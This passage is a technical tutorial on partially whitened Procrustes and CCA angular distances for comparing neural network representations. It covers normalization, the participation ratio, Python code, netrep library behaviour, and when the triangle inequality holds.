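If every network has the same n, for instance after reduction to 100 principal components, the first two differ by a constant factor, and it doesn't matter much which one a study uses as long as it reports the choice. (The tie in the example moves from 0.33 to 0.22 under the mixed formula, and from 0.01 to 0.03 under ridge.) The choice matters more when widths differ. The table shows the ratio of R's large direction to a small one after applying the mixed formula at α = 0.5, for R itself and for two wider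 versions. One version adds the 97 tiny directions of size 0.01 used earlier, and the other adds an exact duplicate of every unit.

| Scaling before whitening | R, 3 units | 97 tiny directions added | Every unit duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Divide by √m, with m = 1,000 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| Unit mean variance per direction | 2.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Unit total variance | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

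Duplicating the units multiplies every s by √2, and dividing by √m doesn't correct for this. The weakness of unit mean variance is that it depends on how many directions we count. The tiny directions hold almost none of the squared response, yet adding them more than doubles the ratio. Columns of zeros have a similar effect if they count towards n, as in the last column of the table. So when a narrow network is padded to match a wide one, n must be the narrow network's number of nonzero singular values.

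Unit total variance is the steadiest of the three here, but R's one dominant direction helps it. When the variance is spread over many directions, each one's share shrinks as the network gets wider. For example, a small network might have two directions of size 2 and two of size 1, and a wider one 200 of each. After scaling to unit total variance, the mixed formula at α = 0.5 reduces the ratio of the larger size to the smaller from 2 to 1.24 in the small network and to 1.03 in the wide one, so the wide network is whitened more. With unit mean variance, the ratio is 1.39 in both. Since a few directions usually dominate neural data, unit total variance seems the better default, and unit mean variance the better choice for networks whose variance is spread widely.

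Standardizing each unit separately, so that every column has variance 1, also removes the units of measurement, but it is worse than any of these options. *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening* (2026) does this before applying the mixed formula to the volumes of brain regions (with α reversed, so that α = 1 is full whitening). It makes sense there because each column is a named region and there is no reason to rotate the columns. For networks, it makes the distance depend on rotation. If directions of size 10 and 1 lie on separate units, standardizing makes them equal, which is already full whitening. If the same two units are first rotated by 45°, both have the same variance, so standardizing leaves the 10 to 1 ratio intact. The Procrustes distance between the two standardized versions is then 39.3°, when it should be zero because the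 originals differ only by a rotation.

### Reporting how much whitening took place

Normalization makes α reproducible, but a reader still can't tell from "mixed, α = 0.5, unit norm" whether the whitening was strong. That depends on the singular values. It helps to report the participation ratio, a standard measure of how many directions share the variance:

PR = (Σ f(s)²)² / Σ f(s)⁴

If k directions have equal size and the rest have size zero, PR is k. Multiplying all the sizes by a constant doesn't change PR. For R at α = 1, PR is 102²/10,002 = 1.04, so R behaves almost like a network with one direction. At α = 0, PR is 3²/3 = 3.

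| Formula, α = 0.5 | PR of R, raw | PR of R, unit norm |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1.13 | 2.19 |
| Power | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Ridge | 2.68 | 1.08 |

Unlike α, these numbers sort the cases by how much whitening took place. The α at which A and B tie ranged from 0.01 to 0.505 depending on the formula and units, but the participation ratio at the tie is always 2.67, because f(s)² is always in the proportions 2:1:1 there.

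Other summaries could serve a similar purpose. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) covers several, including NE Sum, which measures the degree of whitening, and α-ReQ, which fits a power law to the eigenvalues and calls the exponent α. That exponent is unrelated to the α in this report, and a small value means the variance is already spread out. The participation ratio has the advantage of not assuming a power law, which would be hard to fit to three directions.

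The participation ratio can't replace the name of the formula, however. The earlier pair of networks shares R's three directions but has different tiny ones. On the raw matrices, ridge at α = 0.5 and the mixed formula at α = 0.545 both give a participation ratio of 2.70, but the angle between the networks is 5.6° under ridge and 50° under the mixed formula. Ridge reaches 2.70 by shrinking the large direction towards the two of size 1, while the mixed formula does so by enlarging the tiny directions.

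A methods section should give the formula, the normalization, α, and the participation ratio before and after whitening, with its range if there are many networks. A wide range after whitening would show that the same α left some networks far whiter than others. The section should also name the software. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) provides a Python repository that can run the same measure from different packages, and its example compares the Procrustes angle in netrep with the one in repsim, the package from Lange and colleagues. Those two angles should agree, since Procrustes does no whitening. At α = 0.5, the packages would give different results for the same data if each followed its published formula, because only one formula divides by m.

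## Computing the distance step by step

Once a study has settled on a formula for f(s), a normalization and a value of α, computing the distance between two activation matrices X and Y takes eight steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean from X and from Y.
2. Divide each matrix by its norm, or apply whichever other normalization the study uses.
3. Compute the SVD of each matrix. Keep the directions U and the singular values s, and drop any direction whose singular value is zero apart from rounding error.
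4. Replace each s with f(s).
5. Multiply each column of U by its new size to get a matrix P. Do the same for Y to get P′, then compute PᵀP′.
6. Find the singular values of PᵀP′ and add them up.
7. Divide the sum by ‖P‖ ‖P′‖, where ‖P‖ is the square root of the sum of f(s)².
8. Take the arccosine.

The factor V from the SVD drops out, because it only rotates the units.

To compare R, A and B in raw units, we skip step 2. With the mixed formula at α = 0.5, the singular values 10, 1 and 1 become 5.5, 1 and 1, so ‖P‖² is 32.25 for all three networks. R and A share only u1, so PᵀP′ has one nonzero entry, 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25. The cosine is 30.25/32.25 = 0.938, and the angle is 20.3°. R and B share u2 and u3, which contribute 1 each, so the cosine is 2/32.25 = 0.062 and the angle is 86.4°.

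| Formula, α = 0.5 | f(10) | ‖P‖² | R to A | R to B | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 5.5 | 32.25 | 20.3° | 86.4° | 80.2° |
| Power | 3.16 | 12 | 33.6° | 80.4° | 74.7° |
| Ridge | 1.41 | 3.98 | 60.2° | 59.8° | 69.3° |

The last column shows why step 6 uses the singular values of PᵀP′ rather than its diagonal. The shared direction u4 is the largest direction in B but one of the smallest in A, so its entry (5.5 under the mixed formula) lies off the diagonal. Adding up the diagonal would give zero and an angle of 90°. The sum of the singular values counts the match wherever its entry lies, because it already accounts for the best rotation, so there is no need to construct that rotation.

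In Python, the whole procedure is short:

```python
import numpy as np

def prepare(X, f):
    X = X.astype(float)
    X = X - X.mean(axis=0)
    X = X / np.linalg.norm(X)          # omit for raw units
    U, s, _ = np.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)
    keep = s > 1e-6 * s[0]
    t = f(s[keep])
    return U[:, keep] * (t / np.linalg.norm(t))

def angle(P, P2):
    c = np.linalg.svd(P.T @ P2, compute_uv=False).sum()
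    return np.degrees(np.arccos(min(c, 1.0)))
```

For the mixed formula, f is `lambda s: a*s + (1 - a)`. Dividing by the norm of t inside `prepare` performs step 7 in advance.

Two of these lines guard against rounding error. Rounding can push the cosine of two identical networks slightly above 1, where the arccosine is undefined, so the code caps it at 1. The arccosine is also very steep near 1, so an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the cosine, about one rounding error in single precision, becomes an angle of 0.02°. The code converts the activations to double precision first, which makes this error negligible.

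### What it costs, and what can be reused

Williams and colleagues report that the running time per pair grows as O(mn² + n³), where m is the number of inputs and n is the number of units. The decompositions in step 3 and the product in step 5 each take time proportional to mn², and computing the singular values of the n × n product takes time proportional to n³. With 10,000 inputs and 512 units, mn² is about 20 times n³.

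The matrix P depends on only one network, so a program can compute it once per network and store it. Williams and colleagues compared 2,000 image classifiers, which form 1,999,000 pairs. Decomposing both matrices afresh for every pair would take almost four million decompositions per layer instead of 2,000. The saving is only a constant factor, because each pair still needs its own product PᵀP′. Their experiments on these classifiers took 260 core-years, including pilot runs and some work that they left out of the paper. The distances they reported used α = 1, which applies no whitening.

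The overlaps UᵀU′ depend on neither α nor the formula, so a sweep over α can compute them once per pair and reuse them. Each new setting then only requires rescaling the rows and columns of UᵀU′ and finding the singular values of the resulting n × n matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations. When there are many more inputs than units, trying ten values of α under all three formulas therefore takes much less computation than 30 separate runs.

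In Williams's netrep library, `partial_fit` whitens one network's activations and `finalize_fit` aligns a pair of networks. The function `pairwise_distances` in `multiset.py` stores the whitened matrices only if the user sets `enable_caching=True`. The metric class has a method with the same name that whitens both networks again for every pair. The method's documentation lists the caching option, but the method doesn't accept it. It does spread the pairs over several processors, and in the example notebook it handled 2,016 pairs of small networks, with 1,024 inputs and 64 units each, in seven seconds on a machine with 128 processors.

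### Working from similarities between inputs

The same distance can come from a matrix that doesn't mention units at all. The kernel matrix K = XXᵀ, computed from the centred X, has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the inner product of the responses to two inputs. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, showed that the Procrustes distance between X and Y equals the Bures distance between K and K′ = YYᵀ, a distance known from quantum information theory and optimal transport. For the angle, their result reads

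cos θ = Tr[(K^(1/2) K′ K^(1/2))^(1/2)] / √(Tr K · Tr K′)

The denominator is ‖X‖ ‖Y‖, because the trace of K is the sum of the squared entries of X. For the numerator, let M = K^(1/2)Y. The matrix inside the outer root is MMᵀ, so the trace of its root is the sum of the singular values of M. Since K^(1/2) = U S Uᵀ, M has the same singular values as S UᵀY, which is a rotated version of XᵀY. The numerator is therefore ‖XᵀY‖∗, as before.

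To apply partial whitening to K, we replace each nonzero eigenvalue s² with f(s)² and leave the zero eigenvalues at zero. For R under the mixed formula, the eigenvalues 100, 1 and 1 become 30.25, 1 and 1, and the angles match those in the table above.

The mixed formula applies only to the nonzero eigenvalues of K. Centring alone gives K at least one zero eigenvalue, and a network with fewer units than inputs has many more. The formula turns s = 0 into 1 − α, so applying it to every eigenvalue would add the same missing directions to both networks. At α = 0, every kernel matrix would then become the identity and all distances would be zero.

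Building K takes time proportional to m²n and the later steps take time proportional to m³, so using K takes less computation than using the covariance matrix when there are fewer inputs than units. With 1,000 images and 100,000 units, the covariance matrix needs 80 gigabytes in double precision and the kernel matrix needs 8 megabytes. The code above already avoids most of the extra computation and memory, because a thin SVD of X keeps at most m directions. The kernel form is mainly useful when X doesn't fit in memory or when only similarities between inputs are available. In the first case, K can be summed over batches of units. In the second, a published table of Euclidean distances between responses is enough, because squaring the distances, centring the rows and columns and multiplying by −1/2 gives K.

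With so few inputs, however, α can't be set close to 0. Centred responses to m inputs have at most m − 1 independent directions. If both networks' responses use all m − 1, they span the same space, and the CCA distance (α = 0) between the networks is 0° whatever they compute.

### Networks of different widths

The eight steps also work when X and Y have different numbers of columns. If one network has 64 units and the other 256, PᵀP′ is a 64 × 256 matrix, and we sum its singular values as usual. Harvey and colleagues point out that this definition satisfies the triangle inequality without requiring us to make the widths match.

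Padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros gives the same angle, provided the zero singular values stay at zero. Bugs are common here because a standard SVD routine returns a column of U for every singular value, and the columns for the zeros are arbitrary orthogonal patterns. If we pad R to 100 columns and apply the mixed formula at α = 0.5 to all 100 singular values, the 97 arbitrary patterns each get size 0.5 and together account for 43% of the total squared response. The `keep` line in the code removes them.

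The netrep documentation specifies α above 0 for padded data because full whitening (α = 0) is undefined for empty columns. However, α = 0 also works in practice because the library sets a floor on the eigenvalues. This floor makes the whitening multiplier for an empty column about 3,162, and the column's zeros remain zero after multiplication. The resulting angle is correct, the same as if the code had skipped the empty columns.

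The library computes the Euclidean distance incorrectly because the step that restores the original variance treats the empty padding columns as if they had been whitened to size 1. At α = 0, a 64-column matrix padded to 256 columns ends up with a quarter of its original variance.

Even when the calculation is correct, the angle at α = 0 partly reflects the difference in width between the networks. The whitened matrices have norms √64 = 8 and √256 = 16, and at most 64 canonical correlations can equal 1, so the cosine can't exceed 64/(8 × 16) = 0.5. The CCA angle is therefore at least 60°, even if the wide network contains every direction of the narrow one. Procrustes distance penalizes the extra directions only in proportion to their size. For example, a one-unit network that responds with 10·u1 is 54.7° from R at α = 0, 14.4° under the mixed formula at α = 0.5, and 8.0° at α = 1.

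The alternative is to project every network onto the same number of principal components, p, as Williams and colleagues did with their mouse recordings. They kept 100 components per brain region and excluded regions with fewer than 100 neurons. Projection removes the width effect at α = 0 because every network then has p directions, provided no retained singular value is zero. But it discards the smaller directions, which a low α is meant to bring out. For example, if we keep only the top component of R, A and B, the angle from R is 0° for A and 90° for B at every α. With the full matrices, B is closer at α = 0.

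Near α = 1, using the full matrices is simplest and loses nothing. Near α = 0, a common p is usually better if the question is about which directions the networks share, not how many each has. The value of p then belongs in the methods section, because at low α it can matter as much as α.

### Convolutional layers

For each image, a convolutional layer produces an array with height h, width w and c channels. There are two ways to turn the arrays for m images into an activation matrix. Flattening makes every channel at every position a separate column, which gives an m × hwc matrix. Folding treats every position in every image as a separate input, which gives an mhw × c matrix.

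The first layer that Williams and colleagues analysed in their image classifiers has 32 × 32 positions and 128 channels. Flattening the positions and channels together gives 131,072 columns and a covariance matrix with about 17 billion entries. Folding the positions into the rows leaves 128 columns and a covariance matrix with 16,384 entries. For m images, h × w positions and c channels, folding reduces the computation time from O(mh²w²c² + h³w³c³) to O(mhwc² + c³).

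Flattening and folding also measure different things. After flattening, the alignment can mix positions as freely as channels. Williams and colleagues illustrated this with images of handwritten digits. Under the flattened metric, a set of images was equivalent to the same set with its pixels scrambled, because scrambling only reorders columns. After folding, the same rotation of the channels applies at every position, so scrambling the positions in one network changes the distance. Folding is therefore the better default for layers that keep a spatial layout.

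Centring a flattened matrix subtracts a separate mean at each position, whereas centring a folded one subtracts a single mean per channel, taken over all images and positions. A pattern that is the same for every image, such as an edge effect at the border, therefore stays in the folded data as variance. Subtracting the mean response across images at each position before folding removes it.

Both networks need the same positions for their rows to match, so when the spatial sizes differed, Williams and colleagues enlarged the smaller layer by linear interpolation. They also tried shifting one layer circularly relative to the other, so that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, and searched all h × w shifts for the smallest distance. They dropped the search because the best shifts were typically close to zero. The netrep function `convolve_metric` still includes it and returns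 the distance at every shift. The function whitens both layers again for each shift, which is unnecessary because a circular shift only reorders the rows of the folded matrix and leaves its covariance unchanged.

A folded matrix can have tens of millions of rows, too many to decompose directly. But the calculation only needs XᵀX, YᵀY and XᵀY, and a program can add these up over batches of images after subtracting the channel means. The first two give V, S, V′ and S′, and the overlaps follow as

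UᵀU′ = S⁻¹ Vᵀ(XᵀY)V′ S′⁻¹

Using the covariance loses precision because it squares the size of each direction. In double precision, directions smaller than about 10⁻⁸ times the largest are lost to rounding error. In single precision the limit is around 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is high enough to affect the small directions that the mixed formula enlarges. The covariance sums should therefore be computed in double precision even if the activations are not.

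### Using netrep

The class for these distances in netrep is `LinearMetric`:

```python
from netrep.metrics import LinearMetric

metric = LinearMetric(alpha=0.5, score_method="angular")
metric.fit(X, Y)
distance = metric.score(X, Y)
```

On the raw matrices R and A, this returns 0.354 radians (20.3°). The default is α = 1, and Williams recommends starting there. Distances reported with the default settings of `LinearMetric` are therefore Procrustes distances, with no whitening. By default the class also centres the columns and pads the narrower matrix with zeros, but it does not normalize.

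`fit` finds the column means and two matrices that whiten and rotate X and Y into a common space. `score` applies them to any data passed to it, so a user can fit on some inputs and score on others. The score equals the result of the eight steps when it is computed on the data used for fitting, but on held-out data it can be larger and has different mathematical properties.

The other option for `score_method` is `"euclidean"`, which returns the distance between the aligned matrices instead of the angle. At α = 1, it gives 2.0 for R and A and 14.1 for R and B. Unlike the angle, this distance grows with the number of inputs. Readers can practice with real code in the notebooks from neurostatslab's *Comparative Analysis of Neural Population Codes*, which accompany a tutorial at the 2026 COSYNE neuroscience conference. The first notebook covers Procrustes distance and its extension to linear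 invariance.

The library's `GaussianStochasticMetric`, which compares networks whose response to the same input varies from trial to trial, has another parameter called `alpha` that is unrelated to whitening. *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks* (Duong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a weight between 0 and 2. The squared distance between mean responses gets weight α, and a squared distance between the noise covariances gets weight 2 − α. At α = 0 only the noise covariances count, at α = 2 only the means count, and at α = 1 both get equal weight.

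Both classes accept a value of 0.5, so the software won't raise an error if the two parameters are confused. Both also default to 1, which means plain Procrustes in `LinearMetric`. In the stochastic class, the setting closest to plain Procrustes is 2, but even at that setting the code leaves the responses uncentred and multiplies the distance by a constant. A paper that uses both classes should give the two parameters different names.

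## When the result is a true metric

A metric has to meet three conditions. The distance is zero only between items that count as the same, it is equal in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality,

d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y)

for every third network Z. In other words, a detour through Z is never shorter than the direct route. If two networks are each within 10° of a third, they must be within 20° of each other.

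Williams and colleagues designed the shape metrics to have this property, which the earlier scores based on CCA and CKA lacked. They state that the angular distance is a metric for every α from 0 to 1. This is correct as long as the processing of each network, including the value of α, doesn't depend on which network it is compared with. Several common practices violate that condition.

### Why the triangle inequality holds at every fixed α

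Williams and colleagues prove the result in their paper's *Supplementary Information*. The proof has three steps, and α matters only in the first.

We first turn each network into a point. Centring, normalizing and partly whitening X, then dividing by the norm, gives a matrix P of norm 1. If we read its entries as the coordinates of one long vector, P is a point on a sphere of radius 1. This calculation uses no other network. If the networks differ in width, we can pad the whitened matrices with zeros to the width of the widest.

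Next, show that angles between points on a sphere obey the triangle inequality. Call the three points P, M and N, with an angle a between P and M and an angle b between M and N. We can split P and N into a part along M and a part at right angles to it:

P = cos(a) M + sin(a) E

N = cos(b) M + sin(b) F

Here E and F have norm 1 and are orthogonal to M. The inner product of P and N is then

⟨P, N⟩ = cos(a) cos(b) + ⟨E, F⟩ sin(a) sin(b)

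Since ⟨E, F⟩ is at least −1, the right-hand side is at least cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b), which equals cos(a + b). A larger cosine means a smaller angle, so the angle between P and N is at most a + b.

Last, bring in the rotations. Write g for the plain angle between two points and d for the angle after the best rotation. Let Q₁ be the rotation that brings M closest to P, and Q₂ the one that brings N closest to M. Applying Q₂ and then Q₁ to N is one possible way of aligning N with P, though perhaps not the best, so

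d(P, N) ≤ g(P, NQ₂Q₁)

≤ g(P, MQ₁) + g(MQ₁, NQ₂Q₁)

= g(P, MQ₁) + g(M, NQ₂)

= d(P, M) + d(M, N)

The second line is the triangle inequality on the sphere. The third holds because rotating two points by the same Q₁ doesn't change the angle between them.

The last step used the facts that rotations and reflections form a group (combining or inverting them gives another rotation or reflection) and are isometries (they leave distances unchanged). Williams and colleagues prove the result for any group of isometries, in one proposition for the Euclidean distance and another for the angle. It therefore also covers alignments that only reorder units or shift images circularly.

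Without the isometry condition, a score can fail to be symmetric, as a metric must be. Linear regression allows general linear maps, which are not always isometries, and its score depends on which network is the predictor. In the running example, the reference network R predicts the one-unit network 10·u1 perfectly, but the one-unit network accounts for only 100/102 of R's squared response.

The proof doesn't depend on the form of f, so the triangle inequality holds for the mixed, ridge and power formulas, for netrep's version with a floor on the eigenvalues, and for any other f that processes one network at a time. It holds even if f standardizes each unit separately, although the distance then depends on rotation. A poor choice of f can still make the distance uninformative.

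### How the linear heuristic fails

Williams and colleagues call the older score, 1 minus the mean canonical correlation, the linear heuristic, and they use the same name for 1 − cos θ at other values of α. It differs from the angular distance only in leaving out the arccosine, but this breaks the triangle inequality, as the running example shows at α = 1.

| Pair | Cosine | Linear heuristic | Angle |
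|---|---|---|---|
| R and A | 100/102 | 0.020 | 11.4° |
| A and B | 10/102 | 0.902 | 84.4° |
| R and B | 2/102 | 0.980 | 88.9° |

The distance from R to B through A is 0.020 + 0.902 = 0.922, which is less than the direct distance of 0.980 and so violates the triangle inequality. The angles satisfy the inequality, since 11.4° + 84.4° = 95.8° is larger than the direct angle between R and B.

The score 1 − cos θ violates the triangle inequality because it is close to θ²/2 for small angles. Halving a small angle therefore divides the score by about four, so two short steps add up to less than one long step. For example, an angle of 20° scores 0.060, but two steps of 10° score 0.015 each, or 0.030 in total. Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, prove that any score that increases with the angle between vectors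 and curves upwards near zero violates the triangle inequality for some triple of vectors.

They also give a metric that avoids the arccosine, the square root of (1 − cos θ)/2, which ranks pairs in the same order as the angle. For the shape metrics, this square root equals half the Procrustes distance between the matrices scaled to norm 1, which Harvey and colleagues note is a metric. In the example, these distances are 0.099, 0.672 and 0.700, so the detour of 0.771 is longer than the direct route of 0.700, as the triangle inequality requires.

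Williams and colleagues looked for violations in two real collections, using the linear heuristic at α = 1. Among 48 mouse brain regions, 17 of the 1,128 pairs (1.5%) had at least one. In the first layer they analysed from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of image classifiers, 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs (10.1%) had at least one. They also tested a standard version of representational similarity analysis, which compares two networks by the rank correlation between their tables of dissimilarities between inputs, and found violations in 14 of the 1,128 mouse pairs.

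They had expected more violations in large collections and among networks that lie close together, where the arccosine is most curved. The two rates don't separate these causes. For a pair of brain regions, only 46 other regions could provide a shorter indirect path, whereas for a pair of the 2,000 classifiers, 1,998 others could. The higher rate among the classifiers may therefore partly reflect the larger number of possible paths.

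The choice of score also changed the clustering of the brain regions. Hierarchical clustering merges the closest regions first and records the merges as a tree. The trees from the linear heuristic and from the angle were about 85% similar. The difference can't be attributed entirely to triangle violations, because Williams and colleagues used Ward's linkage, which depends on the sizes of the distances, and the arccosine changes those sizes for every pair, including pairs without a violation. Single or complete linkage would have produced the same tree shape from both scores, because under those methods only the ranking of distances determines the order of merges.

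### What a distance of zero means

The angle can be zero for two different activation matrices because the alignment is meant to ignore rotations, so it is a pseudometric on the matrices themselves. It becomes a metric when we treat all matrices at distance zero from each other as one item. Most authors give this distinction little attention. Lange and colleagues put it in a footnote, and *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) drops the "pseudo" as standard practice in this literature. The distinction matters when choosing α, because α determines which networks count as the same.

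At α = 0, the distance is zero when the two networks have the same set of directions, even if those directions differ in size. This happens when Y = XW + b for some invertible matrix W and constant offset b. If W isn't invertible, Y loses a direction and the distance is positive. For example, R is 35.3° from a copy of itself that lacks u3.

Reducing the data to a fixed number of principal components can also destroy this invariance, as Lange and colleagues point out. A linear map can amplify some directions and shrink others, and so change which components are kept. Suppose network C has the same three directions as R but with the first two singular values swapped, so that its values on u1, u2 and u3 are 1, 10 and 1. If we keep all the directions, the CCA angle between R and C is 0°. If we keep only the top component of each, R is left with u1 and C with u2, and the angle is 90°.

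For any α above 0, if we first scale the networks to norm 1, the distance is zero only when one is a rotated and possibly rescaled copy of the other. Suppose two normalized networks are at angle zero. They must have the same directions, and their new sizes must be proportional, so f(s′) = c·f(s) along every direction for some constant c. All three formulas increase with s, so if c were above 1, every s′ would be larger than the matching s, and the second network would have the larger norm. If c were below 1, the first would. Since both norms are 1, c must be 1 and all the sizes must match.

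The change at α = 0 is not abrupt, however. The angle between R and C shrinks smoothly towards zero as α falls.

| α (unit norm) | Mixed | Power | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1° | 78.1° | 78.1° |
| 0.5 | 28.9° | 52.4° | 73.2° |
| 0.1 | 4.4° | 11.1° | 54.2° |
| 0.01 | 0.4° | 1.1° | 17.0° |
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |

You can approximately ignore linear differences without setting α to exactly 0, but how small α must be depends on the formula. At α = 0.1, the mixed formula nearly removes the difference between R and C, while the ridge formula still places them more than 50° apart.

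Without normalization, the mixed formula can give an angular distance of zero between two networks that are not rotated or rescaled copies of each other. For example, one network might have singular values 10 and 1, and another 21 and 3 along the same two directions. At α = 0.5, these become 5.5 and 1 for the first network and 11 and 2 for the second. The ratios match, so the angular distance is zero, although the Procrustes angle between the networks is 2.4°. At the same α, the rescaled copy described earlier, with singular values 100 and 10, is 4.1° from the first network.

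The same thing happens at every α strictly between 0 and 1. Under the mixed formula, any network whose singular values satisfy

s′ = cs + (c − 1)(1 − α)/α

for some c above 1 is at angular distance zero from the original. The ridge formula has similar coincidences. At α = 0.5, for instance, it gives angle zero between singular values (10, 1) and (0.990, 0.577). The power formula has none, because s^α and s′^α can be proportional only if s and s′ are. These coincidences don't affect the triangle inequality, but they do mean that a distance of zero has no simple interpretation on raw data.

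### Choices made separately for each pair

The proof requires each network to be represented by the same point in every comparison. If a setting depends on which pair of networks we compare, R can be one point when we compare it with A and another when we compare it with B, and we can no longer combine the inequalities.

Choosing α separately for each pair can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose we choose the α that minimizes each pair's angle, to find the best match. R and A are closest at α = 1, where their angle is 11.4°. R and B are closest at α = 0, where their angle is 48.2°. A and B are closest at an intermediate α, where partial whitening makes the large direction √2 times the size of a small one, and their angle is 69.3°. Going from A to B through R gives 11.4° + 48.2° = 59.6°, which is shorter than the direct distance. Tuning α on each pair's held-out score can cause the same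 problem.

For a fixed list of α values, both the average of the angles and the largest angle are metrics. The average satisfies the triangle inequality because the inequalities for the separate values add up. The largest angle satisfies it because the inequality holds at whichever α gives the largest angle between X and Y, and replacing the two angles on the right with their own maxima over the list cannot make that side smaller.

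Computing α from each network alone also keeps the triangle inequality. We could, for example, choose each network's α so that its participation ratio after whitening reaches a target. The networks would then have different α's, but each would still be a single point. However, more networks would count as the same. Suppose two networks have the same two directions, with singular values 10 and 1 in the first and 3 and 1 in the second. With the power formula and a target participation ratio of 1.8, the first gets α = 0.15 and the second α = 0.32. Both end up with a size ratio of √2, so the angle between them is zero, although their Procrustes angle is 12.7°.

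Computing α from the whole collection, such as by averaging over all the networks, still gives a true metric within that collection. But adding a network changes α and therefore every distance, so distances computed before and after the addition don't belong in the same matrix.

Choosing the number of principal components separately for each pair can also violate the triangle inequality. For example, one might reduce the wider network in each pair to the width of the narrower. When R and A are each compared with the one-unit network 10·u1, they are reduced to their top component, u1, so both distances are 0°. When R and A are compared with each other, they keep all three directions, and at α = 0 the distance between them is 70.5°, which is more than the sum of the other two distances.

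Dividing the sum of the canonical correlations by the smaller width gives the same three numbers without discarding any components, so it also fails. The denominator has to be the product of the two norms, which is √n · √n′ at α = 0. The denominator is worth checking in SVCCA and PWCCA, two variants of CCA that truncate or reweight the directions.

Using the same number of components for all networks keeps the distance a true metric, as does any truncation rule that depends on only one network at a time. For convolutional layers with different spatial sizes, enlarging the smaller layer of each pair to match the larger one can break the metric, because a layer's representation then depends on which layer it is compared with. Resizing every layer to one common size avoids this. Comparing each pair on whichever inputs both networks have seen carries a similar risk, because the inputs can change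 from pair to pair.

The zero-padding in Williams's netrep library is also a pairwise choice, because it depends on the width of the other network in the comparison. It distorts the Euclidean distance but not the angle. At α = 0, the one-unit networks 10·u1 and 10·u2 are 14.1 apart. When either is compared with a four-unit network that has size 1 on each of u1 to u4, the padding halves the one-unit network's size and the distance is 4.4. Going from one one-unit network to the other through the four-unit network therefore gives a total of 8.7, which is less than the direct distance and violates the triangle inequality. Users who want Euclidean distances with α below 1 should bring all the networks to the same width themselves.

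### Fitting on some inputs and scoring on others

Fitting the alignment on training inputs and scoring it on test inputs guards against overfitting, but the resulting scores are not a metric. The proof relied on the best rotation being at least as good as any other, including the combination Q₂Q₁. A rotation fitted on the training inputs is the best for those inputs, but Q₂Q₁ may do better on the test inputs.

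Three networks with one unit each, X, Y and Z, can satisfy the triangle inequality on the training inputs and violate it on the test inputs. With one unit, the alignment can only keep the sign or flip it. Suppose that on the training inputs the correlation is 0.5 between X and Z, 0.5 between Z and Y, and −0.5 between X and Y. The fit keeps the sign for the first two pairs and flips it for X and Y, so all three training distances are 60°. If all three units then respond identically to the test inputs, the test distances are 0° from X to Z, 0° from Z to Y, and 180° from X to Y. This happens at every α, because whitening only rescales a single unit.

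Real violations should be much milder when there are plenty of training inputs and the alignments are stable. But netrep's tests don't rule them out, because they check the triangle inequality only at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 and always fit and score on the same data. The tests are also easy to pass. They use random matrices with 31 inputs and 30 units, which all span the same 30-dimensional space after centring, so every distance is zero at α = 0. At the other two values, random matrices of this size are nearly equidistant, and equal distances satisfy the triangle inequality under almost any score.

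Two methods use held-out inputs and still give a metric. The first learns only the whitening on the training inputs, applies it to the test inputs, and finds the best rotation on the test inputs. Each network's whitening matrix depends on that network alone, so the proof applies, although the rotation can still overfit the test inputs. The second aligns every network to a common template on the training inputs, as hyperalignment does, and compares the aligned test responses without further rotation. Each network then has one rotation instead of a different one for each partner. But the distances depend on the template, and two networks that match each other well may have a larger distance between them if both match the template poorly.

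Whatever the procedure, it takes little code to check a finished distance matrix D for violations:

```python
bad = np.zeros(D.shape, dtype=bool)
for k in range(len(D)):
    bad |= D > D[:, [k]] + D[[k], :] + 1e-9
print(bad.sum() // 2, "pairs have a shortcut")
```

Like the 2021 figures, this counts pairs with at least one shorter detour. A count of zero shows only that there are no violations among these networks.

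### Which analyses need the property

Fast nearest-neighbour search depends on the triangle inequality. Structures such as ball trees group items around a centre. If a query is far from the centre and all the items in the group are close to the centre, the inequality guarantees that none of them is close to the query, so the search can skip the group. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) warns that such searches may return incomplete results when the distance violates the inequality.

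Suppose we use the linear heuristic at α = 1 to search for the nearest neighbour of B, and a group centred on R contains A. The distance from B to R is 0.980 and the distance from R to A is 0.020, so the triangle inequality would imply that A is at least 0.961 from B. If the search had already found a network 0.95 from B, it would skip the group and miss A, which is 0.902 from B.

A search that compares the query with every network avoids this problem. It also finds the same neighbours under the linear heuristic as under the angle, because the two rank all pairs identically. For a few thousand networks whose full distance matrix is already available, a tree saves little. The triangle inequality is more useful when the collection is too large to compute every distance.

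In clustering, the triangle inequality limits how far apart two members of a cluster can be when both are close to a third. Some theoretical guarantees for clustering algorithms depend on it, as do accelerated versions of k-means that skip distance calculations. The algorithms will usually run without it, but their output is harder to trust. *Quantifying Differences in Neural Population Activity With Shape Metrics* cites clustering and nearest-neighbour regression as reasons to use a symmetric distance that obeys the inequality, and applies the approach to recordings from mice and non-human primates.

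Studies that treat a network as a path through its layers also need the triangle inequality. Lange and colleagues compare the steps between successive layers with the direct route from input to output, which makes sense only if the direct route is never longer. They add that being a metric is not enough. For example, a distance of 0 between equivalent networks and 1 between all others is a metric, but it doesn't measure how far apart different networks are. They therefore also require the distance between two representations to equal the length of a shortest path between them. The Procrustes angle meets this requirement because it is the length of an arc on the sphere.

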